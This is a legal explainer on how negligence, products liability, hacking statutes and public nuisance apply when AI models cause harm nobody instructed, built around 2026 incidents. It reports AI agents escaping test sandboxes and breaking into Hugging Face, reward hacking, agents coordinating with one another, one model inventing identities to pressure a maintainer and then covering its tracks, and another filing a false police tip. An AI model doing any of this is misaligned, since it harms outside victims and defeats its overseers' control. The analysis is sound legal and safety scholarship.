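# Negligence and products liability for harm an AI developer's model does without instruction

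## What must a person harmed by an AI model prove?

Negligence and products liability are the two main grounds on which an injured person in the United States can recover money from a company that didn't intend the injury. Both belong to tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. They have become important for artificial intelligence because AI models sometimes do damage that neither their developer nor their user asked for. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models under test got out of an isolated computer environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The victim of such an act will usually have to show either that the developer was careless (negligence) or that the model was a defective product (products liability).

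US tort law is mostly state law, and judges made much of it one case at a time, according to *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The fifty states therefore have separate but related bodies of tort law, and van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung warn in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that states may end up treating AI developers quite differently. The main example below is California, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there. All four are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

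### Models, agents and tests

A model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules someone wrote. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares an ordinary program to a vending machine, which dispenses a drink when someone inserts a coin and presses a button, and contrasts it with a spam filter that develops its own sorting rules from examples of good and bad email. Because no programmer wrote those rules, nobody fully determined in advance what the filter would do with a given message. An agent is a model set up to take actions, such as running programs or using websites, over many steps and often with little supervision. The same unpredictability extends to everything the agent can access.

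Developers use evaluations to test what a model can or will do, and some of these measure dangerous abilities. In ExploitGym, an evaluation that OpenAI runs, a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. For this test, OpenAI turns off its production classifiers, the filters that stop its public models from pursuing high-risk hacking. The company wants to know the most a model could do, which the filters would partly obscure, so that it can decide what safeguards the model will need before release.

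With those protections off, the developer relies on running the agent in an isolated test environment, or sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that restrict which code a model can run and whether its actions can affect the outside world. OpenAI still let some of its agents fetch software packages through an internal server that was connected to the internet, and it set tighter or looser rules depending on the task. Other testers deliberately allow internet access. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, did this in evaluations of OpenAI models so that the agents could find their own tools and work in conditions closer to those of a real attacker. The degree of isolation is therefore a choice, and a negligence case is likely to depend on it.

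In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer is testing an unreleased model on a hacking exercise in a sandbox. The model cannot solve the exercise, so it uses an unknown flaw in the server that supplies its software packages to reach the internet. It then logs in to a wedding photographer's server with a password that leaked years ago and deletes the photographer's archive to make room for its own working files. Its instructions were to solve the exercise, and they did not mention the photographer or anything else outside the sandbox.

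### Why the claim is against the developer, and why intent is hard to show

The photographer cannot sue the model, because courts give judgment only against people and against organisations, such as companies, that the law treats as persons. The model also owns nothing with which to pay. Legal personhood for AI systems is a scholarly proposal (Herbosch cites a 2021 article by Alicia Lai), but other scholars would rather hold someone behind the model responsible. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar 2026) describes an approach that three Harvard-based researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, base on medieval English animal law. Under it, if a system has a clear owner, the owner is responsible for what it does, as he would be for his dog.

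Existing law has a rule that looks as if it might do this job. An employer is generally liable for torts that an employee commits while carrying out the employer's business. But the rule passes on to the employer a wrong that a human being has committed. A model owes nobody a legal duty, so on the orthodox view there is no wrong of the model's to pass on, and the photographer has to find fault in something that people at the developer did or failed to do. (Or else a defect in the product.)

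To accuse the developer of an intentional wrong, the photographer would ordinarily need to show what some person at the company knew or wanted. Some torts, such as battery, require proof that the defendant acted intentionally, and some statutes have a similar requirement. California's computer-crime law covers someone who "knowingly and without permission" gains access to another's system, and a nonprofit invokes that wording against OpenAI in a lawsuit covered in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Claimants commonly prove such a state of mind from an instruction, such as an email ordering the break-in or the commands an employee typed. Here the only instruction was to solve the exercise. The agent may have left a written record of its reasoning, which can look bad for the developer. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent wrote "This is arguably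 unauthorized," but those are the model's words, not those of a person at the company.

Negligence and products liability do not require proof of intent. A driver who hits someone while looking at a phone, for example, is liable without having meant to hit anyone. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that courts are more likely to award punitive damages, extra money to punish the defendant, for intentional torts. In an ordinary negligence case, the photographer can expect at most compensation for the loss.

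### The standard of proof and the stages of a lawsuit

A civil claimant faces a lower standard of proof than beyond reasonable doubt. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 200. Obligation to Prove* (2025), a standard jury instruction for the state's civil trials, requires a party to prove that something is "more likely to be true than not true". If jurors cannot decide which side the evidence favors on a point, they must find that the party with the burden has failed to prove it. Uncertainty about why an agent did something, or about what would have stopped it, therefore hurts the photographer's case, because the photographer must prove every element of the claim. But jurors weigh all the evidence, whichever side produced it, and the developer holds much of the evidence that could help the photographer, including the agent's logs, the alerts, and the staff discussions about how tight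 to make the sandbox.

The photographer will see that material only if the case gets far enough. U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, describes the steps, which are broadly the same in California's courts. The claimant files a complaint. The developer can ask the judge to dismiss it (this request is called a demurrer in California), arguing that the law would offer no remedy even if every allegation were true. If the judge doesn't dismiss the complaint, discovery follows, in which witnesses answer the other side's questions under oath and each side must hand over documents.

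The claimant may next face a motion for summary judgment, in which the developer argues that no dispute of fact needs a trial. Once a defendant in California has made an adequate initial showing, the claimant must "set forth the specific facts" that require a trial, according to the statute quoted in a Santa Barbara Superior Court ruling. A photographer who can say only that the sandbox must have been badly built, because the agent got out of it, may lose at this stage unless the judge accepts the escape itself as evidence. If the claim survives, it goes to trial, with a jury if either side wants one. A claimant from another state with more than $75,000 at stake can go to federal court instead, where the standard of proof is the same.

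Most cases never get that far, because judges dispose of some and the parties settle many others, often on secret terms. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that this is a problem for a new technology, because courts develop tort law through the cases that reach them, a final judgment can take years or even decades, and settlements remove most of the viable claims along the way. In 2024, they saw little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose frontier models.

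### Negligence

Under California's jury instruction on negligence, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the claimant must prove that the defendant was negligent, that the claimant suffered harm, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Lawyers divide the same claim into five elements: duty, breach, factual cause, legal cause and damage.

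Duty is the obligation to take care toward the person who got hurt. Under section 1714 of California's Civil Code, everyone owes it by default, and judges make exceptions only where public policy clearly supports them. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the state's supreme court listed the considerations, which include how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the conduct was connected to the injury, how much a duty would burden defendants, and whether insurance is available. The judge decides whether a duty exists, and does so for a category of conduct rather than for the particular case. In the photographer's case, the judge would ask whether careless testing of agents that can hack is likely enough to damage strangers' computers, and would not yet examine this agent or this sandbox. A developer that wins on duty can get the case dismissed before it has handed over any logs.

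Breach is the failure to take the care that a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances, and a jury normally decides whether it occurred. There is no fixed list of required precautions. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect courts to look at precedent and expert opinion, and to give real weight to any violation of a safety statute or departure from industry practice. The photographer would do best to identify a specific failure, perhaps that the developer left the package server connected to the internet or that someone dismissed an alert. The developer will reply that it built the sandbox to prevent this kind of harm and that nobody knew of the flaw. Breach is probably the hardest element for the photographer to prove.

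Factual cause means that the loss would not have happened without the breach. Suppose the developer carelessly left the package server connected to the internet. If the agent would have found another way out even with the server disconnected, the carelessness did not cause the loss, and the claim fails. When an agent is very capable, the developer can make this argument about almost any single precaution. The argument is uncomfortable for the developer, though, because it raises the question of why the company was running the test at all.

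Even where the breach caused the loss, the connection must be direct enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. This requirement, called legal cause or proximate cause, usually means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the injury. The judge considers foreseeability in general terms when deciding duty, and the jury considers it on the particular facts when deciding both breach and legal cause. Whether an event was foreseeable depends a good deal on how one describes it. Anybody who tests a hacking agent can foresee that it might break into an outside computer. The developer's lawyers will instead describe the event as the loss of a wedding archive to free up disk space, which sounds like a freak accident.

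Finally, the person must prove damage of a kind that the law recognises. Injury to people and damage to physical property clearly qualify, but courts are more reluctant to compensate purely financial loss, such as lost revenue. Deleted photographs do not fit neatly into either category.

Van der Merwe and colleagues discuss a similar hypothetical, in which a computer worm escapes a company's test environment and damages millions of machines. They think the company would plausibly be liable under existing law. But in that example researchers had asked the model to write the worm, whereas nobody asked the photographer's agent for anything aimed at the outside world. Their companion example is closer to the photographer's case. A user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. They find liability plausible there too,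 because the developer could arguably have foreseen such behaviour. On their reading, a negligence claim can succeed without an instruction to do the harmful act, and the argument is instead about what the developer should have expected.

### Products liability

Products liability is a form of strict liability, so the claimant need not prove carelessness as such. In outline, the claimant must show that the defendant was in the business of selling the product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1200. Strict Liability* (2023) covers three kinds of defect, and the notes to it quote definitions from the Restatement, the American Law Institute's influential summary of common-law rules:

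- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, however careful the maker was.
- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and its absence makes the product not reasonably safe.
- A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced those risks, and their absence has the same effect.

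The photographer's products claim would probably fail, even if the model was defective, because the developer had not released it. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court tied strict liability to an article that the manufacturer "places on the market", and this model had only ever run inside the company. The photographer did not need to have bought anything from the developer. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the same court protected bystanders too, reasoning that they need more protection than buyers because they ordinarily have no chance to inspect the product or choose a reputable maker.

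In a variation on these facts, the developer has released the model, and the photographer's accountant pays to use it as an agent. When told to tidy a shared folder, it deletes the archive. The model is on the market, but it is unsettled whether software of this kind counts as a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues reported in 2024 that the most common answer appeared to be no unless the software was part of a physical object.

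If a court did treat the model as a product, the photographer would struggle to prove a manufacturing defect, because every customer gets the same model and this one did not obviously depart from the design. (Herbosch would classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which might help.) A design claim seems more natural, because the photographer could propose an agent that asks for confirmation before it deletes anything. For a warning claim, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) requires a risk that was known, or knowable from generally accepted scientific knowledge, at the time of sale. None of these claims requires proof that anyone at the company was careless, but the photographer would still have to identify a defect and connect it to the deletion. California courts have repeatedly held that strict liability is not "absolute liability"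 and does not make a manufacturer the insurer of its users' safety.

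## What have models done without instruction, and whom did it harm?

The photographer's case is invented, but several organisations went through something similar in 2026. Hugging Face's case is the best documented, mainly because OpenAI published a long technical report about it on August 26. OpenAI is the company most likely to be sued, so its account needs to be read with some care. However, the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the models' behaviour.

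### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation described above, and some of its tasks may be impossible. In OpenAI's internal runs, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. The agents rarely gave up on any of them, and some agents had far more room to reason than OpenAI's customers get. They looked for the answers online, a kind of cheating that AI researchers call reward hacking, and inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions. The unsolved tasks seem to have prompted much of this behavior. Agents in separate runs began exchanging messages, which OpenAI had not intended, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from the unsolved set.

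OpenAI had told its agents to hack something, but they chose a real company as the victim without being told to. This probably helps a claimant argue foreseeability, because the harmful behaviour was so close to the behaviour under test. Hacking by a bookkeeping agent would be much harder to foresee.

An internal research model carried out most of the intrusion. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to persist at long tasks and collaborate with other agents. Only a few staff used it, and OpenAI never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy, played a smaller part. One agent running on it executed code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. But the version being tested lacked the filters and other safeguards of the version on sale. A products liability claim would therefore face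 difficulties with both models, though less obviously with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents got out through the shared service that supplied their software packages, and they reached the public internet on July 8. OpenAI had already seen agents misuse that service, and how it responded matters a good deal for proving carelessness. The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems lasted from July 11 to July 13. Once the agents could run commands on one server, they got administrator access to several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

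According to Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself before OpenAI disclosed who was responsible. On July 16 Hugging Face announced that it believed an autonomous AI agent had broken in, but it did not know whose. Its staff had first tried to defend the network with a model from a leading American lab, but that model's restrictions on hacking, which the attacking agents did not have, interfered with the work. The staff then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

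On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, eleven days after the agents reached the internet and six days after the break-in ended, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity inside its own research infrastructure, which the agents had also been attacking. While investigating on July 20, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to its own incident, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed it publicly on July 21. A victim with weaker security might not have noticed the break-in at all, as happened in some of the cases below.

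### What Hugging Face and others lost

The agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that Hugging Face uses to process its users' datasets, and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories. They collected credentials for the company's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging platform, and dozens of keys to other companies' services. They also altered one private repository, but the change never reached a working product.

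OpenAI describes the internal data that the agents obtained as limited, but some of what they took belonged to users, including a 731-megabyte private file from one user's account. A smaller private archive ended up, encrypted, on a public Hugging Face page. Both came from CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. A benchmark is arguably worth less once models have had a chance to see its contents, so its owners may have lost something even though they still have their files.

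OpenAI's report gives no figure for what any of this cost. Hugging Face must have spent a good deal of staff time containing the attack, replacing credentials and finding out what the agents had read. It also can no longer be confident that its private code is private. But OpenAI reports no deleted data or interruption of service there. Because Hugging Face still has everything the agents copied, its loss is harder to describe and value than that of the photographer, who lost an archive.

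Hugging Face hasn't sounded like it is preparing to sue, either. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in a statement quoted by Kahn and Forlini that the company was "grateful for the collaboration with OpenAI". OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol to use in defending its systems.

The agents used two other parties' property on the way. One was a person or company with an account at a storage platform that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The account's credentials had leaked earlier, and the agents kept stolen credentials and other working files there from July 9 to July 13. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the platform beyond the use of that account. The other was a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The agents took over the customer's container, a sealed-off space for running a program, and launched part of the attack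 on Hugging Face from it. Modal says its platform was not compromised, so only the customer might have a complaint. Either bystander might struggle to show a loss worth suing over. They could also have been questioned about the attack, since anyone tracing it would have found their accounts first.

### Tests that were online by mistake

OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier to reach the internet. In another group of cases, the people running the tests wrongly thought there was one. These cases involve Irregular, a firm that runs security tests on AI models for their developers.

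In a notice dated August 4, OpenAI describes exercises in which Irregular told OpenAI models to find hidden information in a simulated network and told them they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left them online. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and the model broke into the real website, which it mistook for part of the simulation. It then found credentials for the site and used them to operate it. Irregular has found no effect beyond that site's own data. The model did not need a previously unknown flaw and appears to have used a basic weakness.

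OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face had meanwhile led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three break-ins, all connected with Irregular's test environment and all following the same false assurance that the model was offline:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain name matched that of a fictional target. It extracted credentials and got access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.
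- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude took that company's credentials and used them to get further in.
- An internal research model could not reach its fictional target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic's follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), adds a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out in January. Anthropic had missed it in its first search. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

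These models roughly followed their instructions but acted against the wrong people. If a demolition crew were given the right street name but the wrong town, one would look first at whoever wrote the work order. The comparison is weaker for the runs in which the model had reason to doubt that it was in a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet it saw was fake. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

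Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay more in the test set-up than in the model's values. This explanation is more reassuring about AI behaviour but could be worse for Anthropic in court, because people set up the test and negligence law concerns what people failed to do. The company also concedes that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner. It attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, so a claimant might sue both firms and leave them to dispute who was responsible for the misunderstanding.

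Two of the three companies in the July report had not detected the intrusions when Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. The earliest incident was in April. Victims can't bring a claim over a break-in they don't know about, so compensation in such cases depends partly on developers searching their own records and disclosing what they find.

### A test that was online on purpose

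The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had meanwhile been running a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst of these, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. In a separate run, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view, and it registered accounts with outside companies. According to OpenAI, the same model also made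 a server carrying attack code reachable from the internet, but the set-up did not work.

Nobody had asked the agents to deceive anyone. AISI's instructions identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack, but did not specify what they were allowed to do on the open internet. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also made the task look impossible to complete within the rules, but other agents behaved the same way when their task was solvable.

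AISI noticed the activity on July 28, three days after it began, and contained it within about an hour. It found that some of the actions had a limited effect on the outside world, but found no resulting harm. The behaviour was arguably more alarming than anything in the Irregular tests, but a negligence claim requires damage, and the maintainer's alertness seems to have prevented any. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the people who installed it could have considered claims against both the developer that trained the model and the government body that gave it internet access. AISI acknowledges that it had weighed the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved.

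### Ordinary websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes milder cases that arose outside hacking exercises. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that its owner had restricted with an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it left most of the organisations unnamed, partly at their request, which makes that judgment hard for outsiders to check.

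One victim did become public. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, saying it might have information about an unsolved killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. A person given those instructions might well have sent a tip after landing on that page, so it's debatable how far the model went beyond them. The more obvious mistake may have been giving a model such an open-ended task on live websites without excluding the sensitive ones.

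The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic on October 7, more than eleven weeks later. The police then had to search their records for it, which seems to be the only measurable loss. They objected on behalf of other people, pointing out that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families". If the tip had named somebody and a detective had acted on it, that person might have had a serious complaint. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

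The evidence for the last case is thin. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports in a single sentence that a man in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer to make room. Nobody would litigate the loss of one place in a class. But this is the only case here in which a member of the public was using an agent for his own errand, and such cases will probably become common as more people hand errands to agents. The user is also a possible defendant. He didn't ask for a hack, but getting into a full class usually requires someone else to drop out.

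These accounts contain no report of physical injury and no estimate of any loss in money.

| Case | Who ran the model | Was isolation intended? | How it failed | What the model had been asked to do | Who was harmed, and the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | Yes | Agents got out through a shared software service | Solve hacking exercises | Hugging Face: copied code, credentials and some private data, and the cost of responding. Some of its users: copied private files. An account holder at "Organization 1" and a Modal customer: unauthorised use of their accounts or systems |
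| Irregular's tests of OpenAI models | Irregular | Yes | A misconfiguration left the models online | Find hidden information in a simulated network | The owner of a real website: intrusion into the site and its data |
| Claude models in Irregular's environment, from January 2026 | Anthropic, with Irregular | Yes | A misconfiguration left the models online | Break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information | At least three organisations: stolen credentials, access to several hundred rows of data in one case. Fifteen systems ran a harmful package |
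| AISI's exercise, July 2026 | AISI | From AISI's other systems, but not from the internet | The barrier held; agents misused the internet access they had | Break into simulated networks and retrieve hidden information | Maintainers of an open-source project and others whom the agents targeted: AISI found no resulting harm |
| False tip in Philadelphia, July 2026 | Anthropic | No | Does not apply | Invent and perform example tasks on random web pages | Philadelphia police: a false tip in their records and the time spent tracing it |
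| Fitness class in Australia | A member of the public | No | Does not apply | Get a place in a sold-out class | Another customer: allegedly, a place in the class. The operator: allegedly, a break-in to its booking system |

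## What do the first lawsuits ask for?

Hugging Face is the obvious claimant, but it has not publicly sued OpenAI. Others have sued over the break-in, but none of them seeks compensation for Hugging Face. A nonprofit filed the first suit in September 2026, and four more nonprofits and the state of California sued in November. Florida, which was already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, asked a court in September to restrain the company's work on new models. As of mid-November, the press had reported no ruling in any of these cases and no claim for damages by anyone whose systems the agents entered.

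### A nonprofit uses the hacking statute

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code, by knowingly entering Hugging Face's systems without permission or causing something else to enter them. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking or using data from those systems and of introducing a "computer contaminant" (roughly, malicious code).

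LASST cannot sue under Section 502 because that section lets the owner or lessee of a computer sue, and the agents did not touch any of LASST's computers. It relies instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and lets a claimant sue over a violation of almost any other law. Since 2004, however, a private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must itself have lost money or property. To show such a loss, LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours explaining the incident to officials, advocacy groups and the public when they would otherwise have worked on other projects.

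Although this argument sounds weak, LASST has a good precedent for it. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent at least 200 hours responding to a policy that threatened its mission. Hours spent on the lawsuit itself didn't count. OpenAI can point out that LASST spent fewer hours, and that briefing people about an AI accident is arguably an AI safety group's normal work. If a judge agrees, the case will end before anyone decides whether OpenAI is responsible for its agents.

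LASST isn't asking for damages because private claimants cannot get them under the Unfair Competition Law. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST wants an injunction that forbids OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes this would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. The order would mostly tell OpenAI to obey a law that already binds it, though a court could punish a breach as contempt. The word "knowingly" weakens the order because, after another escape, OpenAI could say that nobody at the company had known about it, which is roughly its position now.

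LASST's fallback argument, which doesn't depend on section 502, is that OpenAI's practice of making outsiders bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions is unfair in itself. It cites a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. A judge could accept this argument without finding that anyone at OpenAI knew of the break-in, but would find it harder to turn into a workable order, because an instruction not to be unfair gives engineers little guidance.

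OpenAI calls the break-in "a serious incident" and the suit "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

The four other nonprofits, whose lawyers include Whitmer, are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists further incidents, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and access to an Australian government healthcare database. It relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Such warnings help show that the companies consider their technology dangerous, but they do not show that anyone knew about a particular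 break-in.

### Whose intent counts?

The federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is even less promising for a claimant because its main provisions require intentional access to a computer without authorisation. A few cover damage done recklessly or by accident, but the access must still be intentional. The software developer Laurie Voss writes in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (2026) that "there's no such thing as negligently hacking someone." California's statute requires knowing access, which is a little easier to prove because a person can know that something will happen without wanting it to.

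The agents clearly aimed to get into Hugging Face, so a claimant could try to attribute that aim to OpenAI, as the law does with the aims of a company's staff. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston whose views Voss reports, accepts that an employer's liability for its staff doesn't extend to models. He illustrates the rule with a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents seem more like the rough bouncer, because they were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, though by means it had forbidden. If they had been human employees, OpenAI would probably be liable.

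Some scholars would close this gap by attributing an AI system's acts to the humans behind it. Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts could do this without treating the system as a person. They point out that courts already infer and impute intent to decide who must answer for an act, and that legal intent has never been simply a matter of what someone was thinking. Their argument makes some sense, since a company has no mind either, and the law already attributes its employees' knowledge to it. A rule based only on what humans knew also rewards a developer for supervising its AI agents less.

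But section 502 and the federal act are criminal statutes, which makes attribution much harder to accept. If an agent's aim counted as OpenAI's in a civil suit, it would presumably count in a prosecution too, and the company could be guilty of a crime that nobody there had contemplated. Courts tend to read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, and in *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka* (2009) a federal appeals court read the federal act that way even though the case was civil. California's Civil Code section 1714.46 stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not clearly establish the state of mind that the claimant has to prove.

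There is one recent case about an agent's access to someone else's systems. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent logged in to Amazon accounts with the customers' permission but not Amazon's, and won an injunction in March 2026. The appeals court put the injunction on hold and heard arguments in June. But Perplexity deliberately sent its agent to Amazon, so even a final win for Amazon would offer little guidance on cases where an agent chose its own target.

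### What OpenAI's staff knew

A claimant who cannot attribute the agents' aim to OpenAI has to show what people at the company knew. According to Lotz, LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

Bot Mutiny lists the dates the complaint uses to support this. Agents used a flaw in the package server to reach the internet by May 26, six weeks before the escape that led to Hugging Face. On June 26 they took administrator control of the server. OpenAI took the server offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7. By July 8, agents were on the internet again.

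The July dates are the most damaging, because somebody must have had a reason for taking the server offline. The May and June dates show when the agents acted, which could be well before any employee noticed. LASST also cites a May attack on RubyGems, a public library of shared code, and intrusions into Australian government websites. These incidents became public only after July, so without internal documents it's hard to say whether anyone at OpenAI knew of them when the tests restarted. But they help LASST argue that the agents will break out again unless a court intervenes.

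Even if an OpenAI engineer knew on July 7 everything the agents had done to the server inside OpenAI, and even that some had reached the internet, the engineer would not necessarily have known that they would break into another company's computers. LASST can reply that section 502 also covers someone who knowingly *causes* access, and that a defendant shouldn't escape liability merely because it couldn't name the victim in advance. This argument is reasonable, but it requires the engineer to have been close to certain that a break-in somewhere would follow.

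Willful blindness is also hard to prove. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court said that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Restarting a test two days after taking a compromised server offline looks more like misplaced confidence than willful blindness. One employee may also have known of the misuse while another approved the new tests, and US courts disagree about whether a claimant can combine what different employees knew.

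However, misplaced confidence is close to an ordinary description of negligence. A jury in a negligence case would ask whether OpenAI should have anticipated a break-in, and the same dates would be much stronger evidence that it should have. So would a May research paper co-written by OpenAI staff. Voss notes that in the paper's tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 hidden answers on ExploitGym but got 90 of them through a flaw other than the assigned one. Finding the wrong flaw in an exercise is very different from hacking a real company, but the result gave OpenAI notice that its models would not stay on the intended path.

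### Does federal law exclude a negligence claim?

OpenAI's lawyers might cite section 1030(g) of the federal act against a claim of this kind. The section lets a victim of hacking sue for compensation, usually after at least $5,000 of loss within a year, but it bars actions "under this subsection" for the "negligent design or manufacture" of computer hardware, software or firmware.

The words "under this subsection" limit the exclusion to claims that rely on the federal act. Hugging Face could still bring a negligence or products liability claim under state law, and a claim under California's section 502 if it could prove knowledge. The exclusion also mentions only design and manufacture, while a complaint that OpenAI ran a test carelessly or ignored an alert is about operation. A claim based on carelessness alone would still fail under the federal act, because the act requires intentional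 access.

### California's public nuisance claim

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that this appears to be the first suit by a US state over the break-in. Bonta alleges a public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law, claims that largely avoid the problem of intent.

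A public nuisance is a condition that harms or obstructs a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as pollution from a factory. The most useful precedent for California Attorney General Bonta is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was hazardous. The state had to show that the companies knew about the hazard, but not that they knew which children it would poison. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta similarly calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

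The break-in itself harmed one company and some of its users, which is rather few people for a public nuisance. Bonta answers that OpenAI's continued testing threatens every computer connected to the internet. As support, he says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. How much danger this posed to the public depends on what happened each time, and there was less if most of these agents never left OpenAI's own systems. Bonta says OpenAI has refused to give him detailed information about all the incidents it knows of, and has answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted communications.

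Bonta's other main allegation is that OpenAI misled people. The company told customers and the public that it robustly monitored its models and tested them in secure sandboxes, but Bonta alleges that it was failing to follow its own internal policies at the time. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he only has to show that such statements were likely to deceive the public. People at OpenAI approved the statements, so this claim doesn't require attributing a model's state of mind to the company. OpenAI will presumably argue that promising safeguards does not mean promising they will never fail.

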